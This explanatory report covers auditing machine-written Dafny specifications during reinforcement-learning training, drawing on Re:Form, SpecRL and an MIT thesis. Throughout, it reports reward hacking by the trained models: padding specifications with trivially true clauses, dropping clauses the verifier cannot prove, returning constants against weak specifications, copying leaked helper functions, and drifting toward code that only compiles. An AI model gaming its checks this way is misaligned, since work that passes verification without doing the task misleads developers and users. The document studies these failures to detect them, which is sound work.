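# Human Audits and Drift Tracking for Machine-Written Specifications During Verified-Code Training

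## Formal specifications, verifier rewards and what an audit looks for

A formal specification states what a program must do, in a language exact enough for a machine to check. It consists of preconditions, which describe the inputs the program has to handle, and postconditions, which describe what must hold of the output. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification for every allowed input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), traces formal verification to the 1960s and notes that it is still used mainly for kernels, compilers, cryptography and similar high-stakes code, because few people can do the work.

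Language models can now do part of that work, and several research groups train them for it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the reward, and one attempt with its output and reward is an episode. Verifiers are useful for scoring because they need no human labeller. But a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. A specification that requires very little is easy to prove, and a verifier accepts it as readily as a stricter one, so the reward can rise during training while the specifications get worse.

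Experts can catch this by reading a sample of episodes, and developers can catch it by recording automatic measures of specification quality at each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at some point in training. Both checks depend on what counts as a good specification, which can be defined in more than one way.

### The method Max

Much of the published training work uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Microsoft Research developed it and Amazon's Automated Reasoning group now supports it, according to *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026). A Dafny programmer writes preconditions on lines that begin with `requires` and postconditions on lines that begin with `ensures`. Each of these lines is called a clause. Dafny turns the code and its clauses into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, and the code verifies if the solver can prove them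 all. Programmers often have to add helper annotations, such as loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop). These help with the proof but are not part of what the method guarantees to its users.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small method called `Max` as its running example. `Max` scans an array `a` of natural numbers and returns the largest as `m`, or -1 if the array is empty. The code is correct, and the question is which specification should go with it.

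The laziest candidate is `ensures true`. It verifies, since every method that has ever been written satisfies it, and it tells a reader nothing.

A more plausible candidate has the precondition `a.Length > 0` and a postcondition that `m` is at least as large as every element. It resembles a definition of the maximum and it verifies, but for the array [3,1,4,1,5] it allows the answer 100, because 100 is at least as large as every element. The precondition is also too restrictive. `Max` handles empty arrays correctly, but the specification excludes them and so guarantees nothing about them.

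The complete specification drops the precondition and has three postconditions: `m` is -1 if the array is empty, `m` is one of the elements if the array is not empty, and `m` is at least as large as every element. The second postcondition rules out 100.

The gap matters because Dafny checks code that calls `Max` against the specification of `Max` and ignores its body. If a caller relies on the result being an element of the array, Dafny cannot prove the caller correct from the weak specification, even if the body of `Max` is correct. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, found the same mistake in a public dataset, in a specification that human reviewers had labelled strong. The method had to compute the largest difference between two elements of a list, but the specification only required the result to be an upper bound on those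 differences.

To measure weakness, Huang and colleagues run the method on an input, record the true output and replace it with a wrong one. For `Max` they list four such faulty outputs. Three are for the input [3,1,4,1,5]: 14 (the sum of the elements), 100 (an arbitrary large number) and 3 (an element, but not the largest). The fourth is 99 for the empty array. They score two candidates against this list, the weak version above and a stronger one. The stronger version has no precondition and adds the clause that `m` is an element, but still lacks the clause for empty arrays. The first and last rows of the table follow from the same definitions.

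| Specification (all four verify) | 14 | 100 | 3 | 99 for the empty array | Kill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | admits | admits | admits | admits | 0/4 |
| Weak | admits | admits | rejects | admits | 1/4 |
| Strong | rejects | rejects | rejects | admits | 3/4 |
| Complete | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 4/4 |

The last column shows the kill rate, the share of deliberately faulty outputs (mutants) that a specification rejects. Both terms come from mutation testing, in which testers plant faults in a program and count how many the test suite catches.

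A kill rate depends on the mutants as much as on the specification. If the mutant list for [3,1,4,1,5] had been 1, 3 and 4, the weak version would have scored 3/3, since all three are smaller than 5. Even a perfect score on a better list proves little. If "`m` is -1" in the complete version were changed to "`m` is negative", it would still verify and reject all four mutants, but it would also allow -7 for an empty array.

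### Soundness, completeness and vacuity

Let P be the set of input-output pairs (x, y) that the program can produce, and S the set that the specification admits. The specification admits (x, y) if the precondition fails for x or the postcondition holds for (x, y), which is written Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y). The weak version of `Max` admits 99 as the output for an empty array because the precondition fails there, so any output is allowed.

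Huang and colleagues define two properties in these terms, for methods that always give the same output on the same input.

- Soundness: P ⊆ S. Everything the program does, the specification allows.
- Completeness: S ⊆ P. Everything the specification allows, the program does.

If both hold, S = P and the specification describes the program exactly.

Verification establishes only soundness. A successful proof shows that no run of the program breaks the specification, meaning that every pair in P also lies in S. The proof does not consider pairs outside P, such as ([3,1,4,1,5], 100), because the program never produces them. Enlarging S therefore never makes a sound specification unsound. The kill rate is an attempt to measure, by sampling, whether S excludes the pairs outside P. It is calculated by taking a few pairs known to lie outside P and counting how many also lie outside S.

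Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, point out that the Dafny verifier sometimes fails to confirm a valid specification but never accepts an invalid one. "Invalid" here means that the program violates the specification, so the guarantee does not exclude empty specifications such as `ensures true`, which no program violates. The verifier's failures to confirm valid specifications may even favour weak ones, since a longer and more exact postcondition gives the solver more chances to fail.

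A vacuous specification is the extreme case of incompleteness, where S contains every possible pair. It can arise from a postcondition that is always true or from a precondition that no input meets, such as `requires false`. The weak version of `Max` is not vacuous, because it rejects 3. Vacuity is often hard to spot. In their models' output, Yan and colleagues found clauses that a text search for `ensures true` would have missed, such as `ensures -1.111 == -1.111` and longer ones that made a claim about every item in a sequence and then ended in "or true".

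### Faithfulness

Both inclusions compare the specification with the program, so neither tests faithfulness, the match between a specification and the intention behind the task. If the user of `Max` had asked for 0 on an empty array, the complete specification would be wrong, yet it would still be sound and complete and would still kill all four mutants.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, illustrates the problem with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one reader expects [1,2,3,4], which keeps one 2, and another expects [1,3,4], which keeps none. Each reading has an exact specification, and no proof can show which one the user meant. Lahiri argues that only the user can decide whether a specification is correct, so everything else is a proxy. He favours tests as the proxy, each pairing an input with the output the user expects. He defines soundness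 and completeness against these tests, whereas Huang and colleagues define them against the program. If `Max` wrongly returned the last element of the array, a specification that described this behaviour exactly would be sound and complete under Huang and colleagues' definitions. It would fail Lahiri's soundness check on any test array whose last element is not its largest.

Tests can contain their writers' mistakes. In the dataset that Lahiri examined in 2024, one test gave the cube of 5 as 25.

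Some faithfulness errors survive automatic checks. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates specifications in Lean, another language with machine-checked proofs. The system writes each postcondition in two forms, one declarative and one that a computer can run on test cases, and a proof then shows that the two forms agree. When the researchers reviewed 300 of these problems by hand against the original descriptions, they found 9 in which both forms encoded the same misunderstanding. The equivalence proofs in those 9 cases were correct because the two forms did agree, even though both stated the wrong requirement.

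### Why training reinforces a weak specification

The training runs of Huang, Yan, Tan and their colleagues all use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. In each step, the model receives a task and produces a group of answers, often eight, and each answer gets a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are). The procedure then adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with limits on how far a single step can go.

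Suppose the task is to write a specification for `Max`, and the reward is 1 if the result verifies and 0 otherwise. Three of eight answers verify, one with the complete specification and two with the weak one. One of the five failures also has the complete specification, and it failed only because the model left out a loop invariant that the proof needed. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each verified answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about -0.77.

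Each of the two weak specifications therefore gets the same push as the complete one, and the near miss gets the same penalty as gibberish. Training moves the model towards whatever verifies most often, which tends to be undemanding specifications, even though the reward calculation doesn't favor weakness as such.

If all eight answers verify, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group has no effect on the model. Tan describes a refinement that discards such groups for this reason. A model that has settled on weak specifications that always verify therefore gets no training signal towards stronger ones, unless the reward includes something besides verification, such as the kill rate that Huang and colleagues add.

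### Who writes the specification

Papers about training models on verified code do two quite different things, and a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about the other.

In specification-writing tasks, the model writes the specification, so specification quality can change from checkpoint to checkpoint. Huang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues give the model a finished Dafny program without its annotations and have it supply them. Wang and colleagues start from a problem description in English.

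In code-writing, as in Tan's Dafny runs, the model is given a specification and writes the program. The model doesn't change the specification, but it may have been weak from the start. If the task uses the weak specification of `Max`, a program that returns the sum of the array will satisfy it, because a sum of natural numbers is never smaller than any one of them. As Tan puts it, "verified" means that the program meets the given specification, which may not be the intended one.

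An audit has to treat code-writing and specification-writing differently. In code-writing, a reviewer can read each task's specification once, before training begins, and a simple comparison of clauses afterwards shows whether the model has altered it. How often the model exploits weak specifications still changes during training. In specification-writing, the model writes a new specification in every episode, so review has to continue throughout training.

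### What indicators can cover and what experts can judge

An indicator is an automatic measure of specification quality, such as the kill rate or the share of vacuous specifications. In principle, a computer can calculate it for every episode. But every indicator is a proxy, so a model can improve on all of them while misreading the task. The kill rate measures how well a specification separates the program from a finite list of mutants, and a count of vacuous clauses catches only the worst cases.

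Experts can judge whether a specification is faithful by comparing it with the task description, but this takes too long to do often. Yan and colleagues cite a figure of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to write specifications for 50 entry-level programs. Reading is presumably faster than writing, but one of Tan's training batches holds up to 128 episodes (16 tasks with eight answers each), and a run has hundreds of batches. Experts therefore see only a small sample, so their findings have a margin of error.

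A binomial confidence interval uses the number of defects in a random sample to estimate a range for the defect rate in the whole pool. If one drew many random samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Wang and colleagues found 21 faulty problems in their review of 300, or 7%, including the 9 shared misunderstandings. All 21 had already passed the automatic tests and a set of language-model judges. If the 300 were a random draw from a much larger pool, the 95% interval for the pool's error rate would run from about 4.6% to 10.5% (by Wilson's formula, a standard choice for small rates). Seven faulty problems in 100 would give the same 7%, but the interval would run from 3.4% to 13.7%.

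The formula assumes random sampling, so a reviewer who selects suspicious episodes cannot use it without adjustment. It also assumes that the reviewer's verdicts are correct. If reviewers miss half the defects, the whole range is too low, and reviewing more episodes only narrows it around the wrong number.

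## Re:Form: verification rose while specifications weakened

Yan and colleagues rewarded models for writing specifications that verify, and also measured how strong those specifications were. Their run shows how far verification and specification strength can diverge. They started from open Qwen-2.5 models in five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model had to return the full Dafny program it was given, with the annotations filled in. The team would have preferred to ask for only the annotations, but in a pilot study existing models struggled to put them in the right places.

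After cleaning, public sources yielded only about 1,200 usable Dafny programs for training, so the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate about 16,000 Python programs into Dafny and write specifications for them. When Dafny rejected a result, Claude received the error messages and tried again, up to ten times. People wrote the prompt templates and spot-checked finished proofs, but nobody reviewed the specifications one by one. The paper calls Claude's specifications the ground truth, and they serve as the reference specifications in everything that follows.

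Supervised training on 3,000 examples (5,000 according to the appendix) taught the models Dafny's syntax. Reinforcement learning used another 4,500 programs with four attempts at each, and the team kept 512 more for evaluation. The 3-billion-parameter model (3B) made 40 passes through its programs in about 20 hours, for a total of 720,000 episodes, or about ten a second. The models write no reasoning before the code, so reviewers can examine only the finished program.

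### Two checks against a reference

The verification rate is the share of outputs that Dafny verifies. Yan and colleagues also measure specification strength with the spec superiority rate, the share of generated specifications that are at least as strong as the reference. To compare a generated specification with the reference, a script inserts two implications into the program and Dafny tries to prove them.

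- Precondition check: Pre_ref ⇒ Pre_gen. The generated specification must cover every input that the reference covers.
- Postcondition check: Pre_ref ⇒ (Post_gen ⇒ Post_ref). On those inputs, the generated specification may admit only outputs that the reference also admits.

Suppose the reference for `Max` requires a non-empty array and ensures that `m` is one of the elements and at least as large as all of them. The results for three candidates are then as follows.

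| Candidate | Precondition check | Postcondition check |
|---|---|---|
| No precondition, and the three postconditions of the complete specification | passes | passes |
| At least two elements required, with the reference's postconditions | fails: excludes [7] | passes |
| No precondition, and only "`m` is at least as large as every element" | passes | fails: admits 100 for [3,1,4,1,5] |

Only the first candidate counts towards the spec superiority rate.

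The comparison has to be combined with verification. A candidate with no precondition and the postcondition `ensures false` would pass both checks, because a false statement implies anything. Dafny would reject it during verification, because no program that finishes can satisfy that postcondition.

Overly strict preconditions are easy to overlook. In a small demonstration, the trained model wrote a specification for a method that divides 100 by an integer `x`. The specification correctly required `x` to be non-zero, but it also required `x` to divide 100 exactly, which the code doesn't need. The program verified, and the paper presents the result as a success. Against a reference that requires only a non-zero `x`, the specification would fail the precondition check at `x` = 3.

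### Training on the verifier's reward alone

The first version of the reward gave an output credit for compiling and for verifying. A later version added credit for passing the two checks. Each cell below gives the verification rate followed by the spec superiority rate, both in percent, on the 512 evaluation programs.

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Verifier reward only | With the comparison added |
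|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
| 1.5B | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
| 3B | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7B | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14B | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

Yan and colleagues report that with the verifier's reward alone, the verification rate rose steeply during training while the spec superiority rate kept falling. This seems to conflict with the table, where the superiority rate is higher after training than before at every model size. Both can be true if the superiority rate rose early, as the models learned to produce programs that verify at all, and then declined. In that case, a developer who measured only the first and last checkpoints would have reported an improvement.

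The weakening is clearer among outputs that verify. For the 3B model, the percentages correspond to 246 verified programs out of 512 before reinforcement learning and 436 after, a gain of 190. The number of specifications at least as strong as the reference rose from 136 to 157, a gain of 21. If every specification that met this standard also verified, the share of verified specifications that met it fell from 55% to 36%. For the 0.5B model, the share fell from 54% to 22%.

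Two habits produced this result. One was padding specifications with clauses that are true whatever the code does. The paper prints a constructor for a nine-cell game board, to which the model attached fifteen postconditions. They include `500 <= 5000` and `"abc" == "abc"`, which each appear twice, and `123 > 122`. None of them refers to the board, but an indicator that only counted clauses would have rated this specification highly. The paper labels all fifteen trivially true, but one, as printed, requires `u+v` to differ from `u+v`. That is false, so Dafny could not have verified the constructor as printed, and whoever selected the example apparently did not read every line.

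The model's other habit was to leave out clauses that Dafny could not prove. The model loses the whole verification reward if even one clause is unproved. If Dafny could prove each clause with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, a specification with five clauses would verify 59% of the time and one with two clauses 81% of the time. Dropping clauses is therefore a quick way to raise the reward, and unlike repairing a loop invariant, it requires no understanding of the program.

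A grid-search task illustrates omission. The method searches a square grid of `n` rows for a princess, marked `p`, and returns her position. Claude's reference specification requires that the grid contain a princess and ensures that the returned position lies in the grid and holds a `p`. The model trained on the verifier's reward harmlessly dropped the requirement that there be a princess, but it ensured only that each coordinate lies between -1 and `n` - 1. Its specification passes the precondition check but fails the postcondition check, because the postcondition admits any cell in the grid, as well as (-1, -1).

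Omissions are harder to catch than padding. A filter can flag `500 <= 5000` without any information about the task, but it would not flag the clause about coordinates, which is relevant and nontrivial. A reviewer has to know the method's purpose to notice that the specification no longer requires the method to find the princess.

### Adding the comparison to the reward

When Yan and colleagues also rewarded outputs that passed the two checks, the spec superiority rate stopped declining. The 3B model finished at 44.7% instead of 30.7%, and the 14B model at 55.3% instead of 37.3%. In one example, before reinforcement learning, the model produced correct postconditions across 128 attempts but never all of them in one attempt, and after training with this added reward, it combined them.

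Training with the comparison lowered the verification rate. Re:Form calls the drop slight, which is fair for the 14B model (6.7 percentage points) but not for the 0.5B model (27 points). Some of that loss is expected because stronger postconditions are harder to prove. A developer who looked only at verification rates would draw the wrong conclusion from these runs. The smallest model trained on the verifier's reward alone verifies 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the largest model trained with the comparison. However, the smaller model matches the reference on only 20.7% of programs, while the larger one matches it on 55.3%.

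Weak specifications remained common even with the comparison in the reward. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures from a 3B model after reinforcement learning and classed 60 as weak, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial. Three of the trivial ones used `ensures true`, and the fourth stated that something equals itself. An automatic search for vacuous clauses would have found 4 of the 64 failures that were weak or trivial. The comparison had already pushed this model away from trivial clauses, so the count doesn't show how common they were under the verifier's reward alone.

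The trained model also repeated the mistake from the weak specification of `Max`. For a method that should return the larger of `x` and `y`, its specification required the result to be at least as large as each of them but did not require it to equal one of them. The code in that demonstration contained a bug, and even this specification was strong enough for Dafny to expose it.

### The spec superiority rate as a drift indicator

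The spec superiority rate, measured at every checkpoint on the same programs, can reveal omissions from specifications that neither the verification rate nor a search for trivial clauses detects. Each comparison with the reference is proved, so a pass holds for every input the reference covers, not just for a list of mutants.

However, it needs a reference specification for each program. Experts can write or correct these once for a fixed panel, a set of held-out tasks that the model attempts at every checkpoint, but doing so for the thousands of tasks in training is much harder. *VeriEquivBench*, a benchmark of 2,389 algorithmic problems, tries to avoid needing references by using a formally grounded equivalence score instead of a match against a reference.

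Any fault in the reference also distorts the rate. If the reference for `Max` were the weak specification from the previous section, a model could write the same weak specification at every checkpoint and score 100%. The postcondition check also covers only inputs that satisfy the reference's precondition. If the reference requires a non-empty array, a specification can pass both checks without usefully constraining the result for empty arrays.

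A poor reference can also penalise a reasonable specification. One of the 60 failures classed as weak concerned weather data. Claude's reference required every reading to be at least -273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius and makes sense for temperature but not for humidity or pressure. The model required humidity and pressure to be non-negative. That fails the precondition check because the reference accepts a humidity of -100 and the model's version does not. Yan and colleagues treat the case as the model falling short of the intended behaviour, but the model's humidity clause is more sensible than the reference's.

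Some of the 60 failures may be unrelated to specification strength. The common error patterns include comparison statements that Dafny could not parse and errors about which memory a function may read. A drop in the spec superiority rate could therefore come from a change in how the model formats its clauses. The quickest way to check would be to read a handful of newly failing specifications.

The rate also scores each specification only as a yes or a no. If the reference has four independent postconditions, a model that drops one and a model that drops all four both score zero. The score also stays the same when a model goes from matching the reference to exceeding it, or back again. Huang and colleagues compare their graded reward with a yes-or-no reward for specification strength.

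Yan and colleagues acknowledge that depending on a reference is a limitation, but reply that a model can pass by writing something stronger than the reference, as theirs sometimes does. For a method that scales a signal, for example, the trained model added a postcondition giving the value of each output's real part. That postcondition had not appeared in the training data or in any of the model's 128 attempts before reinforcement learning. About 8% of the evaluation programs gained at least one such new postcondition within 128 attempts, and more than 17% did with a variant trained without the verification reward. Yan and colleagues suggest replacing the reference with stronger specifications as the model finds them.

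This answers the worry that Claude's ability sets a ceiling on what the model can learn, but it is less useful for measurement. The 8% figure compares the model with its own earlier attempts, so it doesn't show how often the model beats the reference. Three of the paper's four printed examples of novel specifications are also loop annotations, which help the verifier complete a proof but give a caller no guarantees. Replacing the reference midway through training would also make results from different checkpoints hard to compare, because the same specification could pass at one checkpoint and fail at the next.

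Judging by eye whether one specification is stronger than another is also error-prone. The paper describes the comparison-trained model's specification for the princess task as strictly stronger than the reference. Under one of its clauses, if both coordinates are -1, the grid contains no princess. Under the other, if neither coordinate is -1, the position lies in the grid and holds a `p`. As printed, neither clause applies to (-1, 0), so the specification allows that answer even when the grid contains a princess. The reference rules it out, so the example should fail the postcondition check. Either the figure omits something or the researchers missed the gap.

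### Text after the end of the program

These rates did not capture one change in the models' behaviour. For their main results, Yan and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective to discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. They also added an entropy bonus, which rewarded the model for keeping its choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) uncertain so that it would keep trying different specifications. The bonus helped the model find stronger specifications when it had 128 attempts at each program, but it also made training unstable, and training collapsed after roughly 100 steps.

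About 1% of outputs continued past the end of the Dafny program before reinforcement learning, and about 80% did with the entropy bonus. The researchers conclude that the bonus can reward the model for producing surplus text instead of exploring. The model can easily earn the bonus after a finished program because random text there need not weaken the specification, whereas a random token inside a clause could stop the program from compiling. Programs from the 3B model trained this way still verified 73.4% of the time and matched the reference 42.0% of the time, close to the 75.0% and 44.7% without the two extra terms.

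## An MIT Dafny run: what reading five prompts revealed

Yan and colleagues' models wrote their own specifications, so they could weaken them. In Tan's Dafny runs, the specifications were fixed, but the way the model exploited the weak ones drifted. Tan found this by reading logged outputs for five tasks, which amounts to a very small human audit.

### A reward curve that looked healthy

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 618 tasks and kept another 265 for validation. Language models had translated the tasks into Dafny from APPS, a collection of Python programming problems. Each prompt contained an English description, the formal specification, an empty method body to fill in and sometimes helper functions. An attempt earned 1 if the program compiled and verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Altering a `requires` or `ensures`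 line earned 0, as did shortcuts such as `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything.

Every five steps, the model made one attempt at each validation task. The last column of the table gives the range of possible values for the share of those attempts that verified, calculated from the rewards. It is a range because the average reward combines full and partial rewards. An average of 0.581 could mean that 58.1% verified and none of the rest built, or that 53.4% verified and all the rest built.

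| Step | Training reward | Held-out reward | Held-out attempts that verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | not reported | 0.022 | 0% to 2.2% |
| 430 (best held-out result) | 0.595 | 0.581 | 53.4% to 58.1% |
| 500 (end) | 0.752 | 0.539 | 48.8% to 53.9% |

The only visible sign of trouble was a gap between training and held-out reward that opened after step 430. Tan reasonably reads it as overfitting, but the gap would not have led anyone to the weak specifications. Held-out tasks guard against memorised answers, but these validation tasks came from the same source as the training tasks and had the same kinds of flaw, so a model that learned to exploit weak specifications would score well on both.

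A comparison with another model might have raised suspicion earlier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved 36.9% of the Dafny tasks from this source with up to five attempts at each. Tan's much smaller 7B model verified at least 53.4% of its validation tasks with one attempt at each. The two figures cover different selections of tasks, but a result that good from a model that small was worth checking by hand.

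### Two ways to verify without solving the problem

The training software logged the model's outputs for the same five validation tasks at each checkpoint. Validation ran every five steps, so the log contains about 500 programs, most of them short, but only five specifications.

One of the five tasks, Cowbell Packing, has a method that takes two integers and a list and returns an integer. Its only postcondition is `result >= 0`, so the specification leaves out whatever else the description asked for. The model's solution was `result := 0;`, which Dafny correctly verified. A search for vacuous specifications would have missed this one because it does rule out negative answers.

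In another task, Farm-area, the specification defines a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, which computes `a * b - a - b + 1`, and requires the result to equal the helper's value. The model's entire solution was a call to the helper. Tan calls this specification leakage, and also found tasks where a predicate (a function that returns true or false) similarly gave away the answer.

The Cowbell program is wrong, but the Farm-area program is usable because it returns exactly what its specification asks for on every valid input. The leak harms only the training, where the model earns full reward for copying a name from the prompt. The Farm-area specification would have a perfect kill rate, since it allows exactly one answer for each input.

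Farm-area's specification may not be bad. When the answer to a problem is a single formula, a complete specification has to state that formula somehow. Marking the helper as `ghost`, which in Dafny restricts it to specifications and proofs, would stop the program from calling it, but the model could still copy the expression. The task is probably just too easy to teach the model much.

Tan also defines a hack rate, the share of verified outputs that alter the specification or use a forbidden shortcut. These two programs do neither, so both would count as honest successes. A reviewer has to compare the specification with the description to object to the Cowbell program.

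*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tan co-authored, had already warned about such tasks. The team used a model judge, a language model that rates specifications in place of a human reviewer, to catch translations that had made a task trivial. When they then inspected a random sample of translated specifications by hand, they still found a handful with trivial solutions. Some had lost content in translation, and others came from human-written specifications that had never covered the whole description.

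Bursuc and colleagues also kept incomplete specifications on purpose, because repairing them is part of real verification work. That makes more sense for a benchmark than for a training set. Tan's model went through its training tasks about 13 times, and an incomplete specification could give it the same undeserved reward on every pass.

The first run may have used tasks that had not gone through quality checks. Bursuc and colleagues generated 883 Dafny tasks from APPS and kept 677 after compilation, formatting and quality checks, which included a search for near-duplicates. Tan's 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks also total 883. The thesis does not mention the match, but if the run used the unchecked set, near-copies of training tasks may have ended up in the validation set and inflated the held-out reward.

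Five tasks cannot show how common weak specifications were among the other 260, and a sample of that size would more often than not miss a flaw that affects one task in ten. Tan therefore calls the reading diagnostic and does not estimate how common the flaw was. But the reading did show that the flaw existed and how the model exploited it, which was enough to change the rest of the project.

### Credit for code that only builds

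The third pattern in the logs was a drift towards templates that compile whether or not they verify. Tan attributes this to the 0.1 reward for building, which made early training possible because the untrained model almost never produced code that verified.

GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, so even a tenth of the full reward can distort training. On tasks where nothing verifies, code that merely builds is reinforced as strongly as a full proof would be. Suppose two of eight attempts build but don't verify, and the other six earn nothing. The average reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation about 0.043, so each of the two gets an advantage of about +1.73. If those two had verified instead, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, and the advantage would be the same.

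A developer can watch for this by recording the build rate and the verification rate separately, as Tan did in a later run. In that run, the build rate on validation tasks rose from about 5% of attempts to 67%, while the verification rate reached only about 10%.

### Output length and similarity as warning signs

Tan also calculated two automatic measures from the five logged tasks. The first, the number of characters the model added to the program in the prompt, dropped rapidly, and many of the verified outputs consisted of a very short body or a single call to a helper. The second, the character-level similarity between each checkpoint's output and the final output for the same task, rose towards 1 early in training. Tan takes the two together as a sign that the model had settled on short, repeated answers and was no longer working out algorithms.

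Output length alone is an ambiguous sign of exploitation, since a short program may be the right one. In the later run, outputs shrank from about 220 tokens per attempt to about 125 to 130, which Tan treats as benign because performance was improving. Yet in that run's training logs, the first attempt failed in 558 episodes, and in 293 of those the model then submitted empty or almost empty replacements. These replacements may account for some of the shrinkage. Exploitation can also make outputs longer, as with the fifteen padded postconditions in Yan and colleagues' game board example.

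The similarity measure has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint, where it compares the final output with itself. It would also rise in a model that was steadily converging on correct solutions, so only the timing of the rise is informative. Nobody can calculate it until the run has finished, when it is too late to stop training and fix the tasks.

A live version, which Tan did not test, could compare each output with the one from the previous checkpoint. At each checkpoint, the model would attempt the same held-out tasks with random sampling switched off, and a script would remove the text supplied by the prompt from each output. The script would then count the single-character edits needed to turn the old output into the new one, divide by the length of the longer output and subtract the result from 1.

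The script could also compare outputs for different tasks at one checkpoint in the same way, to see whether the model is giving every task the same answer. For example, `result := 0;` and `result := 1;` differ in one character out of twelve and score 0.92. This comparison would catch Cowbell-style constant answers more readily than calls to helpers, because helper names vary from task to task. Length is a better sign of helper calls. If outputs become shorter and more alike while the verification rate climbs, someone should read them.

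### Filtering the tasks with a model judge

Tan responded by changing the training tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored the 2,334 Dafny tasks that had passed Bursuc and colleagues' checks, rating each from 0 to 3 on faithfulness to the description, leakage of the solution and difficulty. The tasks came from APPS and seven other sources. Tan kept 1,149 of them, or 49%. APPS had the lowest share kept of any source, at 196 of 677 tasks (29%), compared with 66% for DafnyBench, a collection of existing Dafny programs. APPS, the source for the first run, therefore looks unusually poor, although some of its tasks may have been dropped for being too easy.

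The exact filter is uncertain. The printed version lists faithfulness twice, requiring a score of at least 2 and then at least 1, along with a difficulty score of at least 1. The second condition is redundant, and there is no condition on leakage. Tan explains that leakage did not have to be 0, so the second condition was probably meant to limit leakage, perhaps to 1 at most. Anyone reproducing the filter should confirm this with the author.

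Tan reports no expert check of Claude's scores. This is a gap because Bursuc and colleagues had already used a model judge when they built the dataset, and the 21 faulty problems that Wang and colleagues found had also passed model judges. Experts could have read a random sample of the tasks Claude accepted and another of those it rejected.

A script could find some weak tasks without a judge. Before training, it would submit a few trivial solutions to every task, such as 0, 1, an empty list and a bare call to each helper function in the postcondition. If Dafny verified any of them, the task would go to a reviewer. This too is only a proposal, but it would have flagged both Cowbell Packing and Farm-area.

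On the filtered tasks, held-out reward rose from 0.003 before training to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline. Tan interprets the lower rewards as evidence that the filtered tasks test real ability more strictly. That may be true, but rewards could also be lower because the filter removed easy tasks, the new set drew on other sources, and the model now had to return its code in JSON. In the later run, which used a larger model and the same format, about 70% of validation attempts initially failed because the JSON was malformed. Reading another batch of verified outputs would test Tan's interpretation more directly than the reward does.

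The final score of 0.097 could have come from a model whose outputs never verified, since the average would be 0.1 if every output built and none verified. At the peak, at least 16% of attempts must have verified.

The filter may have contributed to this. Tan notes that if each attempt at a task verifies with probability p, a group of K attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K. A held-out reward of 0.003 means at most 0.3% of attempts verified before training. With p = 0.003, only about 2.4% of groups of eight would contain a verified program. In the rest, only building can earn a reward, and it earns the same advantage as verification would. By removing the easy rewards, the filter may have left the model with little to learn except how to write code that compiles. The averages fit this explanation but cannot confirm it.

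### The rise from 9.7% to 31.1%

According to the thesis's abstract, multi-turn training raised the verified pass rate on the filtered tasks from 9.7% to 31.1%. In multi-turn training, the model sees Dafny's error messages after a failed attempt and tries again. But the two percentages come from different systems and measure different things.

| | Single-turn run | Multi-turn run |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters |
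| Attempts per task | 1 | up to 4 |
| What the figure measures | average reward, with 0.1 for building | share of tasks verified |
| Before training | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Best checkpoint | 24.7% | 32.5% |
| Final checkpoint | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The abstract compares the final checkpoints, which are 21.4 points apart. The gap between the best checkpoints is 7.8 points, and the larger model, with its extra attempts, already scored about 5 points higher before any training. Tan acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of multi-turn feedback. The rise from 5.4% to 31.1% within the multi-turn run is better evidence that training helped.

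The error messages seem to have contributed little to the final success rate, since 87 of the 90 verified episodes in the validation logs verified on the first attempt. Whether the verified programs also solve the problems in their descriptions depends on how accurately Claude scored the specifications.

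## SpecRL: when the kill rate becomes part of the reward

Tan removed tasks with weak specifications, which is possible only when the specifications exist before training. When the model writes them, the reward has to favour strong ones. Yan and colleagues based this reward on a yes-or-no comparison with a reference. SpecRL, a method from Huang and colleagues, uses the kill rate instead. It produced stronger specifications, but the kill rate is a less reliable indicator of strength once training directly rewards raising it.

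### Building the tests

Huang and colleagues started from Dafny programs that already had specifications and picked one main method in each. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, proposed inputs for the method, including boundary cases and inputs that the existing precondition excludes. The researchers ran the method on each input and recorded the output, so the true outputs don't depend on a language model's guesses. DeepSeek-V3 then proposed plausible wrong values to replace each recorded output, such as results that are off by one.

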